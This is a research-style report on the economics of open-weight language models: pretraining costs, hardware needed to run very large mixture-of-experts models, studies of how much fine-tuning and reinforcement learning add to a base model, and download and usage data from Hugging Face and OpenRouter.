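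MosaicML's MPT-7B has the clearest training cost. The company trained it on a trillion tokens, some of them from RedPajama, using 440 chips for nine and a half days. That comes to about 100,000 GPU-hours, or $200,000 at the $2 an hour that MosaicML charged for a version of the chip with less memory. In the company's tests on 12 tasks, MPT-7B and LLaMA-7B each scored highest on six. Willison (2023) wrote about the release on 5 May, ten weeks after Meta announced LLaMA. Each fine-tuned version of MPT-7B cost between a few hundred and a few thousand dollars, so MosaicML's figures show the same gap in cost between pretraining and adaptation.

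The Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi began training Falcon-40B in December 2022, before LLaMA was public, so the model was not a rebuild of LLaMA, although people often group it with these models. The institute released it in May 2023. For 40 billion weights and a trillion tokens, the rule gives 2.4 × 10²³ operations, a little under half the figure for LLaMA-65B. The institute had the money and staff to train a strong model and did so without anyone else's weights.

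For an organisation that could train its own models, the LLaMA-7B file was worth about $200,000 and a couple of months. But OpenLLaMA and MPT-7B replaced only the smaller LLaMA models, and the 65-billion-weight model took over twelve times as many GPU-hours to train as the smallest. The replacements also cost little partly because Meta had published its method. OpenLLaMA's makers could copy settings that Meta had shown to work, and RedPajama's makers had a list of sources to follow. If a developer publishes nothing, a competitor who wants an equally good model has to rely on its own methods or pay to repeat the experiments.

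### Why the final run understates the cost

These figures cover only the training run that produced each finished model. Developers also pay for smaller experiments, data tests and failed runs. Touvron and colleagues estimated that developing LLaMA took roughly five months on 2,048 chips and used 2,638 megawatt-hours of electricity. The four final runs used 777 megawatt-hours, about 29% of the total. At MosaicML's rate, the final runs would have cost $4.4 million and the whole project about $15 million. The difference is a rough estimate of the extra spending, though some of it may be idle time. Neither figure includes salaries.

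These totals also leave out work the developer did before the project began. MosaicML described its $200,000 run as the result of two years of work on training software and infrastructure. The run had four hardware failures, and the software handled each one without human help. A team renting the same chips without such software would have needed engineers to monitor the run and would probably have wasted some of the chip time it paid for. DeepSeek's $5.6 million figure for V3 also leaves out earlier research and trial runs.

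How much of this spending a weights file saves depends on who holds it. A company with no training method of its own saves the cost of both the experiments and the final run it would need to produce an equally good model. A laboratory that already has an equally good method saves the cost of roughly one final run. The company without a method would still have to pay for its own experiments before it could train a successor.

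### When the file is too big to run

The largest open-weight models are now mixtures of experts, networks that contain many alternative blocks of weights, called experts, and send each token through only a few of them. For these models, N in the rule is the number of weights active for each token. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) describes a model with 80 billion weights, about 3 billion of them active, whose main training stage used 17.5 trillion tokens. The rule gives about 3.2 × 10²³ operations, which is less than LLaMA-65B needed, even though the newer model has more weights and was trained on over twelve times as much text.

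The design has also brought large models within reach of national projects. The *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a model from a South Korean government programme. It has 688 billion weights but activates only 33 billion for each token. By the rule, training it takes about 2.0 × 10²³ operations per trillion tokens, a little over a third of the total for LLaMA-65B.

Kimi K3, from the Beijing start-up Moonshot AI, is much larger than LLaMA-65B, with 2.8 trillion weights, of which 104 billion are active for each token. The company released the weights on 27 July 2026, when the model ranked third in overall intelligence in Artificial Analysis's tests, as Xinhua's *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026) reported. Every trillion tokens of training would take about 6.2 × 10²³ operations, more than all of LLaMA-65B's pretraining. If Moonshot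 used 17.5 trillion tokens, training took about twenty times as many operations as LLaMA-65B's. By this measure, the file saves its holder far more computation than LLaMA's did.

However, the holder needs expensive hardware to benefit. A mixture of experts reduces computation but not memory use, because any token may need any expert, so all of them have to be in memory. Hyperstack's *Deploy Kimi K3 on GPU Cloud for Multi-Node 2.8T Inference* (2026) gives the download size as 1,561 GB. Moonshot already stores the weights in about four bits each, so users can't shrink the file fourfold as Gerganov did with LLaMA. At four bits, LLaMA-7B took up less than 4 GB and fitted on a laptop. Kimi K3 would fill 65 consumer graphics cards with 24 GB of memory each, leaving no room for the text the model is working on.

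vLLM's *Kimi-K3* (2026), a set of instructions for a widely used program that serves models, calls for at least eight of Nvidia's GB300 chips. AMD (2026) got the model running on eight of its own MI355X chips. For efficient service, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026) recommends 64 chips or more. QLoRA doesn't avoid the problem either, because the frozen weights have to stay in memory during fine-tuning too.

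Renting the hardware is possible but rarely makes sense for one person. Hyperstack, a cloud company, ran Kimi K3 on 32 older H100 chips for $64 an hour at its spot rate, or about $46,000 a month. Moonshot charges $15 per million tokens of output, so $64 would buy about 4.3 million tokens directly from Moonshot. If we ignore Moonshot's smaller charge for input, a user would have to generate nearly 1,200 tokens per second around the clock before renting the chips became cheaper.

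Some enthusiasts hope to get round this with second-hand equipment. Hugging Face's *Hosting 3T-Class MoEs (Kimi K3) on Recycled Hardware* proposes keeping the weights in the ordinary memory of an old two-processor server, with a graphics card to help. But the server would have to read roughly 58 GB of active weights for each token, and its 16 memory channels can supply at most about 410 GB a second. That limits it to around seven tokens a second for a single user, which is tolerable for a conversation but very slow for a coding agent that generates hundreds of thousands of tokens.

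Most individuals and small companies will therefore use Kimi K3 on someone else's machines. They still benefit from an open release, because several hosting companies can offer it and compete on price. Someone who held such a file secretly would have no such market and would need to find the chips themselves.

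## Experiments on how much of a derivative's ability comes from its base model

Researchers have studied how much of a derivative model's ability comes from its base model by holding the base model fixed and varying the further training, or by doing the reverse. These experiments are needed because the cost of pretraining measures the money a weights file saves, not how much the file contributes to the derivative's ability.

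### Imitating ChatGPT

In May 2023, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues at Berkeley tested how close chatbots like Vicuna came to ChatGPT in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*. They gathered ChatGPT's answers from public websites and chat servers, then fine-tuned three base models on them: GPT-2, with 1.5 billion weights, and the 7- and 13-billion-weight versions of LLaMA. They varied the amount of training text from 0.3 million to 150 million tokens.

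About 70 crowd workers then compared the imitations with ChatGPT on 255 new prompts, without knowing which model had written which answer. They rated about 70% of the imitations' answers as at least as good as ChatGPT's. But on tests with known right answers, covering academic knowledge, facts and programming, the imitations did no better than their base models, and sometimes worse. Using a larger base model steadily improved the imitations, but adding more ChatGPT conversations didn't.

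The group also used Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge, to score models trained on a narrower dataset. ChatGPT wrote that dataset's roughly 6,000 short factual questions and answers, which are similar to those in the test. ChatGPT itself scored 31.

| Fine-tuning data | LLaMA-7B | LLaMA-13B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17 | 20 |
| Broad ChatGPT conversations | 10 | 15 |
| Short factual questions and answers | 22 | 27 |

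The imitation models had mostly learned ChatGPT's style. When ChatGPT answered with a list, plain LLaMA did the same 13% of the time and the most heavily trained imitation 81% of the time. The share of answers in an authoritative tone rose from 57% to 98%. Raters without specialist knowledge evidently mistook confident, tidy answers for correct ones. Gudibande and colleagues concluded that developers of open models should work on better base models, because low-cost imitation could not close the gap with ChatGPT.

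The table is less one-sided than that conclusion. Moving from the 7-billion to the 13-billion-weight base added three points, while the narrow dataset added five to the smaller model and seven to the larger. Format probably explains part of this, since short exact answers score well on the test and training on the broad conversations makes answers longer. Still, a company that needs one skill may gain more from suitable examples than from a base model twice the size. The finding about broad ability is more secure, because even 150 million tokens is less than a six-thousandth of LLaMA-13B's pretraining text. The experiments did not include reinforcement learning, which later became the main way of improving reasoning.

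### A thousand examples

The same month, researchers at Meta and several universities made a strong early case in *LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) that fine-tuning mostly brings out what a base model can already do. They made the LIMA model by fine-tuning LLaMA-65B on just 1,000 examples. Of these, 750 came from question-and-answer sites and similar sources, and the researchers wrote most of the rest. In tests on 300 prompts, people preferred LIMA's answers or saw no difference in 43% of comparisons with GPT-4 and 65% of those with text-davinci-003, the OpenAI model that Alpaca had imitated. LIMA also beat a version of LLaMA-65B that the team had fine-tuned on Alpaca's 52,000 examples. Both models had the same base, so LIMA's advantage came from the choice of examples.

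Zhou and colleagues proposed the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis, which holds that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that later training teaches it which style and format to use with people. If this is right, a good base model already has nearly all the abilities of a derivative, and anyone with a few hundred dollars and some judgment can supply the rest.

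However, the evidence for this hypothesis came from people's preferences, which had been misleading in the Berkeley experiment. *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024) instead used tests with right answers. It compared the 8-billion-weight Llama 3 fine-tuned on LIMA's 1,000 examples with the same model fine-tuned on 1,000 examples of a specific task, such as school mathematics or questions that require combining several facts. The task-specific examples produced much better results. Good style was therefore not enough to bring out the model's reasoning, but the result doesn't show whether the mathematics examples taught the model new abilities or brought out ones it already had.

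### What reinforcement learning does to the odds

Since late 2024 the dispute has centred on reasoning models, which write out long solutions before answering. Developers train many of them by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a right final answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0. In the most common method, GRPO, the model writes a group of answers to the same question, and the software scores each against the group:

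Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards).

Training then makes the tokens in answers with a positive score more probable and those in answers with a negative score less probable. If two answers out of eight are right, each right one scores about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If all eight are wrong, they all score zero and the model learns nothing from the question. The method therefore depends on a base model that already succeeds sometimes.

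Researchers test whether such training adds ability by comparing models on pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. If the base model solves a problem 1% of the time, its chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts is 1 − 0.99²⁵⁶, or about 92%. Training that raises the 1% to 50% makes a big difference to a user who asks once, but hardly changes pass@256. If training let the model solve problems that were previously out of reach, pass@256 would rise too.

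In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025), Yue, Chen and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-7B, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, increasing amounts of reinforcement learning. They found that its reasoning capacity did not rise when tested on competition mathematics problems they had kept out of training.

| Training steps | Solved in one attempt | Solved in 256 attempts |
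|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Reinforcement learning nearly tripled the model's success rate on the first attempt, but the trained model could solve slightly fewer problems than the base model. Of the 30 problems in the 2024 AIME, an American school mathematics competition, the base model solved 23 at least once. The trained model solved 19, all among those 23. The researchers found the same pattern in programming and visual reasoning, and with six different training algorithms. Lucky guesses don't seem to explain the base model's results. When the researchers read its solutions to 25 easier problems that it rarely got right, they found at least one valid solution for 24 of them.

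Later work found the same thing on other tasks. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) looked at 29 school mathematics problems that a small Qwen model got wrong before training and right afterwards, and the untrained model solved every one within 64 attempts. *Beyond Reasoning* (2026) reports that training also makes models better at recalling facts, but the advantage shrinks as the number of attempts approaches 256, so most of the facts were already in the model before that training.

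Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, traced the gain from reinforcement learning to individual word choices. Reinforcement learning had raised a 4-billion-weight Qwen model's score on 120 AIME problems from 10.0% to 19.3%. The researchers then had the base model write the solutions, but substituted the trained model's token wherever the two models' first choices differed. These substitutions, at about 4% of positions, recovered 90.5% of the gain. Just making the base model begin with "Alright", as the trained model always did, recovered 35%.

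A few changed words can make a large difference in ability, just as one good move can decide a chess game. The base model did not find those words when the researchers made it favour its own most probable solutions, and the 96% of the text it supplied was good enough only after the trained model had steered it. Still, the result suggests that the base model already had most of what was needed to solve these problems.

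### Distillation from a stronger model

Distillation gave a different result. Yue and colleagues compared two models built on the same 7-billion-weight base, Qwen2.5-Math, one trained with reinforcement learning and the other fine-tuned by DeepSeek on solutions from its much larger reasoning model R1. The distilled model solved clearly more problems than the base at every number of attempts, so it had gained abilities that the base lacked or almost never used. DeepSeek had also compared the two methods on a 32-billion-weight Qwen base, and distillation produced the better model there too.

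Training on only 1,000 questions, with solutions from a stronger model, turned Qwen2.5-32B into s1, a capable reasoning model. By LIMA's reasoning, so few examples could probably only have brought out an ability the base model already had. The comparison by Yue and colleagues suggests that a teacher can also add something new, though DeepSeek's training set was far larger than s1's. Either way, the student needed both a strong base model and a teacher, so s1's low cost doesn't indicate how much either cost to make.

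### The puzzle of random rewards

If reinforcement learning mainly brings out existing ability, even a poor reward might be enough to improve a model. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Spurious Rewards* by rewarding answers at random. On MATH-500, a standard set of competition problems, random rewards raised the score of Qwen2.5-Math-7B by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 24.1 for rewarding only wrong answers and 29.1 for rewarding correct ones. Random and wrong-answer rewards rarely helped models from the Llama and OLMo families and sometimes made them worse.

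Qwen's advantage seems to have come from behavior it learned in pretraining. The model often worked through math problems by writing code, even though it could not run the code. It was right 60.9% of the time when it wrote code and 28.0% when it didn't. Every kind of reward, true or false, raised the share of answers that used code from 65% to about 90% or more.

Shao and colleagues argue that random scores strengthen a model's existing habits over many updates, instead of cancelling out, because of a limit that GRPO uses to keep training stable. The software stops raising a token's probability once it has grown by a set fraction in one update. If the limit is 20%, a token that starts at 50% can gain ten percentage points, but one that starts at 1% can gain only 0.2.

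In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues at Fudan University (2025) proposed a simpler explanation, that Qwen had already seen the test. They gave models the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem. Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed the problem word for word 54.6% of the time and correctly answered 53.6% of the unfinished problems, compared with 3.8% and 2.4% for Llama 3.1. On a test published after Qwen's release, Qwen completed no problems correctly. The group then trained Qwen on newly generated arithmetic problems that no model could have memorised. Random rewards gave no reliable improvement and rewarding wrong answers made it worse, but correct rewards raised Qwen's performance above what they regarded as the base model's ceiling. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) likewise argues that false rewards prompt Qwen to retrieve memorised answers.

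The evidence that Qwen had memorised MATH-500 is very strong, which makes the 21.4-point gain a poor measure of hidden reasoning ability. But memorisation cannot fully explain the gains from random rewards, because Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, also found them in some Llama models. They calculated that the clipping limit in GRPO has too weak an effect to teach a model anything directly. They argue that stronger models do better under random rewards because they write fewer wrong answers that could be rewarded by chance.

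A 2026 experiment with OLMo 2 also found gains on newly generated problems, and its results are more relevant to the value of weights. The Allen Institute for AI publishes copies of this 7-billion-weight model from many points in its training, so Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, applied the same reinforcement learning to each. Early copies barely improved even with correct rewards. Later copies improved with correct rewards, and those from the final stage of base training, which uses selected high-quality text, sometimes improved even with random rewards.

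Two of the copies initially scored 3.5% on arithmetic problems. After identical training with correct rewards, one reached 8.5% in its best run and the other reached 55%. A base model's current score can therefore be almost useless for predicting how much a developer could improve it.

In another test, Mao and colleagues took one copy from the end of ordinary pretraining and one that had seen 5 billion further tokens of selected text. They trained both on exactly the same written answers with the same random rewards. When the second copy had written the answers, the first gained 2.9 percentage points on average and the second 13.7. The extra text was only about 0.1% of what the model had already read. (Random rewards remain a gamble. Individual runs varied enormously, and some copies improved mainly in a few lucky ones.)

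### Evidence that training can add ability

ProRL, a 2025 project, provides evidence against the sceptical view of Yue and colleagues. It trained a model for much longer than usual and reported that the model could then solve problems its base had failed even after many attempts. *From Base Rollouts to RL Reasoning* (2026) accepts that result and concludes that the sceptical view applies only to the training methods and durations researchers have tested.

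For ordinary language models, it is hard to determine how much of a derivative's ability comes from its base model, because nobody knows everything in the pretraining data. In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) avoided this problem by pretraining a model only on a small artificial language they had invented. The model learned single steps, such as replacing "ae" with "c" or "bc" with "a". In reinforcement learning, it had to reduce a long string to one letter, and the length limit was too short to solve the hardest strings one step at a time.

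The base model solved none of the problems in the two hardest groups, even with 1,024 attempts at each. After reinforcement learning, the model could reliably solve such problems within 16 attempts. It had discovered valid shortcuts that were not in its pretraining data, such as turning "bae" directly into "a". The researchers could check every step against the rules, so they knew the model wasn't exploiting a scoring error. Fine-tuning the model on its own successful answers improved it faster at first but then stalled, because the model also learned to copy the invalid steps in some of those answers.

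The three researchers got a similar result with Qwen3-4B, a real language model, on simplifying logical circuits, though this was still a narrow task that suited the method. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) found both effects in models they had trained to play chess. On easy puzzles, reinforcement learning strengthened good moves the model already preferred. On hard puzzles, it sometimes raised the probability of correct moves that had been almost absent, but it also reinforced some wrong ones.

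Much of the disagreement is about how rare an ability must be in the base model before it counts as absent. A language model gives every possible text some probability, so with unlimited attempts any base model can solve any problem. Suppose a solution takes ten steps and the base model gets each right 30% of the time. It will get all ten right about once in 170,000 attempts. If training raises the success rate for each step to 90%, the model will solve the problem 35% of the time. For anyone using the model, the ability is new, though one could say that training only made existing steps more reliable.

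This also explains why the results differ so much from task to task. A 2026 review, *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, suggests that training mostly makes a model more reliable at tasks it can already do, and may add new behaviour on tasks near the limit of its ability. That seems to fit the evidence so far best. Yue and colleagues were probably right about the fairly short training runs they examined, but wrong if they meant that there is a fixed limit to what reinforcement learning can achieve.

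### How far a weak base holds back later training

Even in the experiments that favour reinforcement learning, the new abilities built on existing ones. The shortcuts in the artificial language combined steps that the model had learned in pretraining, and when Abdulsalam and colleagues changed the pretraining data, the strategies the model could develop changed too.

Adding a skill that pretraining left out is much harder. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) describes a model that had seen only error-free mathematics solutions and so never learned to correct its own mistakes. LoRA could not teach it to do so, because the skill required larger changes than a small add-on can make. Fine-tuning all the weights worked only when it went on for about as long as pretraining, so a base model that lacks such a skill saves very little of the training needed to add it.

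To measure the trade-off directly, Shen and colleagues pretrained chess models ranging from 5 million to a billion weights and gave them different amounts of reinforcement learning. A model's error at the end of pretraining predicted how well it would play after a given amount of reinforcement learning, and models pretrained on more games also improved faster. The same held for a billion-weight language model they trained on mathematics. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) finds a similar pattern among public models: the best results developers have achieved after post-training rise steadily with the computation used for pretraining, while the base models' raw scores rise much less regularly.

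But the best split between pretraining and reinforcement learning changed as total computation grew. For a chess model with 20 million weights, reinforcement learning's best share rose from 5% to 32%. Pretraining brought diminishing returns, and beyond a certain point extra computation improved the model more when used for reinforcement learning. If the same holds for large language models, post-training will account for more of the ability of the leading laboratories' models. The experiment can't establish that, because its largest models were thousands of times smaller than Kimi K3.

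Research on larger models and practical tasks is less tightly controlled. *Evaluating Agentic Capabilities Before Post-Training* (2026) tested base and finished versions of two recent Chinese models on repairing real software. The base version of one, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, already edited files and ran tests in many of its attempts, but it often failed to recover from mistakes or complete the repair, which the finished versions did more reliably. The researchers used different software to guide the base and finished models, so the comparison can't show how much of the difference came from training.

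### What these results mean for the value of weights

A developer who cannot pretrain has no cheap substitute for a good base model. Training LLaMA-13B on ChatGPT's outputs did not make it as capable as ChatGPT, and GRPO cannot reinforce correct answers that a model never produces. Like Nomic's return to LLaMA, these experiments suggest that weights are worth most to developers who can adapt a model but not make one.

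A base model's ability to solve a problem in 256 attempts is useful, though, mainly to a holder who can identify a right answer. A reliable checker, such as a set of software tests, makes this possible, but someone who wants legal advice or a summary of a report usually can't tell which of 256 answers is best, and wouldn't want to pay for them all. Post-training provides the reliability that is much of what customers pay for. According to *Thomson* (2026), its developers' post-trained version of a large Qwen model scored slightly higher with one answer than the original did when it combined four, at about a quarter of the running cost.

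The more ability post-training adds, the less a base model is worth by itself. It then matters more to know which problems to train on, how to check the answers and how to keep a long training run stable. This knowledge is an algorithmic insight in RAND's sense, and someone who obtains a finished model's weights gets the results without learning the method.

The value of a base model is also hard to judge in advance. The two copies of OLMo that scored 3.5% would have looked equally useless on benchmarks, and only further training revealed that one was far better than the other. A developer choosing between open-weight models can find this out by training several for a short time, which costs little when the files are free, whereas a thief who can steal only one file has to guess.

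## Download and usage data: who builds on open weights and how soon they switch

Open weights cost nothing to download, so developers can change base models whenever a better one appears. How often they switch affects how long a weights file stays valuable to people who cannot train a replacement. Download records are the best public evidence on this but are hard to interpret, because a download can come from a new product, a hobbyist's experiment or an automated software test.

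### Two ways of counting downloads

Two studies have analysed Hugging Face's download records. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked the main language models from well-known developers. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) covered nearly everything people download from the site, including image generators, speech models and the small models that search engines use to compare texts.

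| | Lambert and Brand | Longpre and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Models | About 1,500 | 851,000 |
| Period | November 2023 to March 2026 | June 2020 to August 2025 |
| What counts as a download | Every request for a model file | At most one per user per day |
| What they removed | Abnormal daily spikes, in data up to July 2025 | Models with fewer than 200 downloads |
| Total | 2.04 billion | 2.2 billion |

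The similar totals are a coincidence. If a program fetches the same file every hour, Lambert and Brand count 24 downloads a day and Longpre and colleagues count one. The second team nevertheless reached a slightly higher total because it had over 500 times as many models and a longer period. (Lambert and Brand also give a total of over 3 billion for the same models and period. They do not explain the difference, but the larger figure may include the spikes.)

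The counting method also affects which developer seems to be ahead. By September 2025, Lambert and Brand had counted 325 million downloads of Alibaba's Qwen models and fewer than 130 million of DeepSeek's. Longpre and colleagues, looking at models released in the year to August 2025, attributed 9.6% of downloads to DeepSeek and 4.6% to Qwen. The samples differ in other ways, but the reversal suggests that much of Qwen's lead in the first count comes from software that repeatedly downloads small models.

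Automatic downloads can keep a model near the top of the rankings long after people have stopped using it. For example, the developers of vLLM, a program for serving models, test their code with a tiny old Meta model, and every test downloads it. To limit this effect, Longpre and colleagues ignore downloads made more than a year after a model's release in many of their comparisons, but this also leaves out older models that people still use.

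Derivative models are harder to count. Lambert and Brand identify them by a tag that names a model's parent, and count a derivative only if its parent is on their list and it has more than five downloads. Uploaders fill in the tag themselves, so the count misses derivatives whose makers leave it out. Longpre and colleagues instead paid trained annotators to trace the origins of 2,875 heavily downloaded models, which account for about half of all downloads.

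Both datasets miss a lot of use. Some developers get models from other sites, such as the Chinese platform ModelScope. If a company downloads a model once and runs it on a thousand machines, that may count as one download. Derivatives that companies keep private do not appear in the data.

The data also contain almost nothing about the LLaMA leak. Lambert and Brand's records begin eight months after it. Longpre and colleagues included only models still public when they collected their data, so any unofficial copy of LLaMA that had disappeared from Hugging Face by then is missing. Neither team could observe downloads through the torrent, and there seems to be no public count of how many people used it.

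### How quickly developers changed base models

The most popular base model has changed twice since late 2023. In December 2023, 57% of the new derivatives in Lambert and Brand's data were built on models from the French company Mistral. Meta's share peaked at 44% in August 2024, soon after it released Llama 3.1, and had fallen to 11% by February 2026. Qwen's share rose from 1% to 69% over the two years to that date. These figures cast doubt on Lambert's remark to Goldman in November 2024 that over 90% of the open models in use derived from Llama, since Meta's share of new derivatives peaked at less than half that.

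Data for individual months are unreliable. Qwen briefly seemed to take the lead in June 2024, but Lambert and Brand attribute this mostly to spam that got past their filter. The longer trend is clear, and it continues in figures from Hugging Face's August 2026 report on open models. Constellation Research quotes the report's count of 151,448 Qwen derivatives, 4.7 times as many as Llama has, with 180 to 210 added each day. Alibaba claims more than 300,000, according to Fortune (2026).

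The latest download figures also vary by source. Fortune reports Alibaba's claim of over 3 billion Qwen downloads in six months, and Hugging Face's 2026 figures of 418 million for Google and 227 million for Meta. theCUBE Research puts Qwen's measured downloads at about 2 billion. Even that is more than twice the 942 million that Lambert and Brand counted for Qwen from November 2023 to March 2026. Use has grown quickly, and Lambert and Brand track only some of Qwen's models.

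People kept downloading Llama even as its share fell. In Lambert and Brand's count, its total downloads rose from 324 million in September 2025 to 476 million the following March, so nearly a third of them came in those six months. The 8-billion-weight Llama 3.1 was still the most downloaded model of its size in May 2026, almost two years after its release, though a running total favours older models. Researchers have also been slow to switch. Keenable's *Llama remains research's dominant open model* found Llama in the titles or abstracts of 1.92% of AI papers in the third quarter of 2026, compared with 1.30% for Qwen. A paper may mention a model without using it, but researchers do have reason to keep using an old model to compare their results with earlier ones.

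The likely explanation is that developers choose the best current model for a new project and leave finished systems alone. Developers who move a fine-tuned product to a new base model have to repeat the fine-tuning and testing, and may gain little if the old version works. Automatic downloads could also produce some of this pattern.

People who use a model without adapting it can switch more easily, and data from OpenRouter show that they switch faster. OpenRouter is a marketplace where developers send requests to hundreds of open and closed models, and changing models there can take one line of code. Lambert and Brand report that Meta's share of open-model use on OpenRouter fell from 37.4% in January 2025 to zero by August. DeepSeek's share reached 75.6% in June 2025 and fell to 31.1% by January 2026, when Xiaomi had 27.2% with a model released the month before.

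Meta's zero is misleading because OpenRouter gave Lambert and Brand data on only the ten most-used open models each month, and no Llama model made the top ten. Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues (2025) had fuller records for *State of AI*, since several of them work at OpenRouter and the others at the investment firm a16z, which has funded it. They found that Llama models handled 3.96 trillion tokens in the year to November 2025, the third-highest total among developers of open models.

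Lambert and Brand also devised a measure of how popular a new release is for its size and age. They divide a model's total downloads so far by those of a strong competitor of similar size at the same age:

RAM(m, t) = D(m, t) / C₁₀(b, t).

A model's score is its number of downloads a given number of days after release, divided by the tenth-highest number for models in its size class at the same age. A score above 1 puts the model roughly among the ten most downloaded of its size. MiniMax M2.1, a Chinese model, scored 4.16 after a week but only 0.78 after 90 days. OpenAI's largest open-weight model, gpt-oss-120b, scored 19 after a week and 20 after six months. Developers who mostly build on Chinese models were evidently willing to use an American one when it suited them.

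Users of closed models switch too, but they more often stay with the same company. Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues found in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (2025) that none of the ten most-used models on OpenRouter in December 2025 had existed in February. But when Anthropic released a new version of its Sonnet model, most of the new version's users came from the old one. Aubakirova and colleagues found that about 40% of the people who began using Claude 4 Sonnet in May 2025 were still active five months later. Llama 4 Maverick never gained a comparable group of loyal users. Some of DeepSeek's users left and then came back, perhaps after trying the alternatives.

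For developers who cannot pretrain, a weight file seems to keep its value as a starting point for new work for about a year, or until someone releases a better one. It can stay valuable in a finished product for much longer, but its value as a starting point fades quickly because free replacements keep arriving. If Alibaba and its competitors stopped publishing weights, the last good release would keep that value until someone else published a better one.

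### Small models, intermediaries and hosts

Most downloads are of models that run on modest hardware. Models with fewer than 10 billion weights account for about three quarters of the downloads in Lambert and Brand's data, and models with 7 to 9 billion account for a third. In February 2026, six small Qwen models had about as many downloads as all the models of OpenAI, Nvidia, Mistral, Moonshot, MiniMax and Zhipu combined. Longpre and colleagues found that, across all types of model, the median model downloaded in 2025 had 406 million weights, while the average was about 20 billion because a few users downloaded very large files.

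Many people download a modified copy of a model instead of the developer's original file. Longpre and colleagues describe a growing group of intermediaries who compress models, convert them to other formats or adapt them for particular uses. Three of these intermediaries accounted for over 22% of recent downloads, and the largest, lmstudio-community, had more than DeepSeek and Qwen combined. It prepares models for a program that runs them on personal computers. Gerganov began much of this work in March 2023, when he compressed LLaMA to run on a laptop. People, often volunteers, now do it for every major release.

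Lambert and Brand leave most of these repackaged copies out of their derivative count, because including them would make a popular small model seem to have many more adaptations than it does. That is sensible for measuring new development, but it leaves out intermediaries who make weights useful to people who lack the skill to prepare them. According to Constellation Research, one of these intermediaries, Unsloth, ranks third in Hugging Face's count as a source of derivatives, behind Alibaba and Google. Many developers evidently fine-tune Unsloth's prepared version of a model instead of the original.

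Large models reach most of their users through hosting companies, so downloads understate their importance. Xiaomi's model barely appeared in the download data when it was handling over a quarter of OpenRouter's open-model traffic. OpenRouter traffic, in turn, understates the use of small models. Aubakirova and colleagues found that small models' share of this traffic had declined, but warned that people often run them on their own machines, where OpenRouter doesn't record their use.

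Aubakirova and colleagues also used OpenRouter's records to estimate what people do with open models. They estimated that about 52% of open-model tokens in 2025 went to role-play, such as interactive stories and chats with invented characters, and 15–20% to programming. They suggest that role-players like open models because these often have weaker content filters. Chinese open models were used more for practical work, with 33% of tokens going to role-play and 39% to programming and other technical tasks. The team based these estimates on labels that software had assigned to 0.25% of the conversations, and did not see the conversations themselves.

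### Open and closed models in the paid market

Many companies use open models, but buyers spend much more on closed ones. The Linux Foundation's *Open Source AI is Transforming the Economy* reports that about 63% of companies use open models. The foundation promotes open software, and the figure does not show how much each company uses them. Nagle and Yue's *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* (2025) measured usage and spending on OpenRouter between May and September 2025. Open models accounted for about 21% of tokens and about 4% of revenue.

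Open models earned so little mainly because they were cheap. Users paid an average of $0.23 per million tokens for them and $1.86 for closed models, although open models scored about 90% as high on a test of graduate-level science. Demirer and colleagues compared models with similar benchmark scores and found that the open ones were 87% cheaper.

Competition keeps the price of open models down. Sixteen companies offered DeepSeek-V3 on OpenRouter, while only OpenAI and its partner Microsoft offered GPT-5. When anyone can host a model, no host can charge much more than the cost of running it. Most of the weights' value then goes to users, and the owner earns little from them once everyone has a copy. The low price therefore doesn't measure what the weights are worth.

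Nagle and Yue then asked whether price and quality explain which models people choose. They fitted the equation

log(tokens) = β_P log(price) + β_B (benchmark scores) + β_O (open) + error,

where β_O measures how much less use an open model gets than a closed one with the same price and scores. It came out between −1.0 and −2.1, or 63% to 88% less use. Some versions of the equation gave results too uncertain to rule out no difference, and the authors do not claim that openness itself puts buyers off. But in one striking case, an open Qwen model beat OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on two benchmarks at about a tenth of the price and still got far less use.

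Nagle and Yue calculate that spending on OpenRouter would have fallen by about 70% if every buyer had switched to an open model that was both cheaper and better on benchmarks. Applied to the whole market, the saving would be $24.8 billion in 2025. This market-wide figure is very rough, because OpenRouter handles only about 1% of the market and the calculation assumes that buyers care only about price and benchmark scores.

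They also estimated that if users of open models had to switch to the cheapest closed model that was at least as good, total spending would rise by only 1.0–3.5%, because the leading laboratories sell cheap small models too. This is one of the few direct estimates of what open weights are worth to people who simply run them, and it is surprisingly low. But it leaves out fine-tuning and private use, and assumes that closed models would cost the same without open competitors, so the true figure is probably a good deal higher.

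### Why buyers paid more, and what changed in 2026

Part of the explanation is that closed models are better at the top of the market. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that they make the fewest errors, while open models lead in the low and middle price ranges. But most buyers do not use the best model available. Demirer and colleagues ranked tokens by the ability of the model that produced them, and found that even the 90th percentile was well below the frontier.

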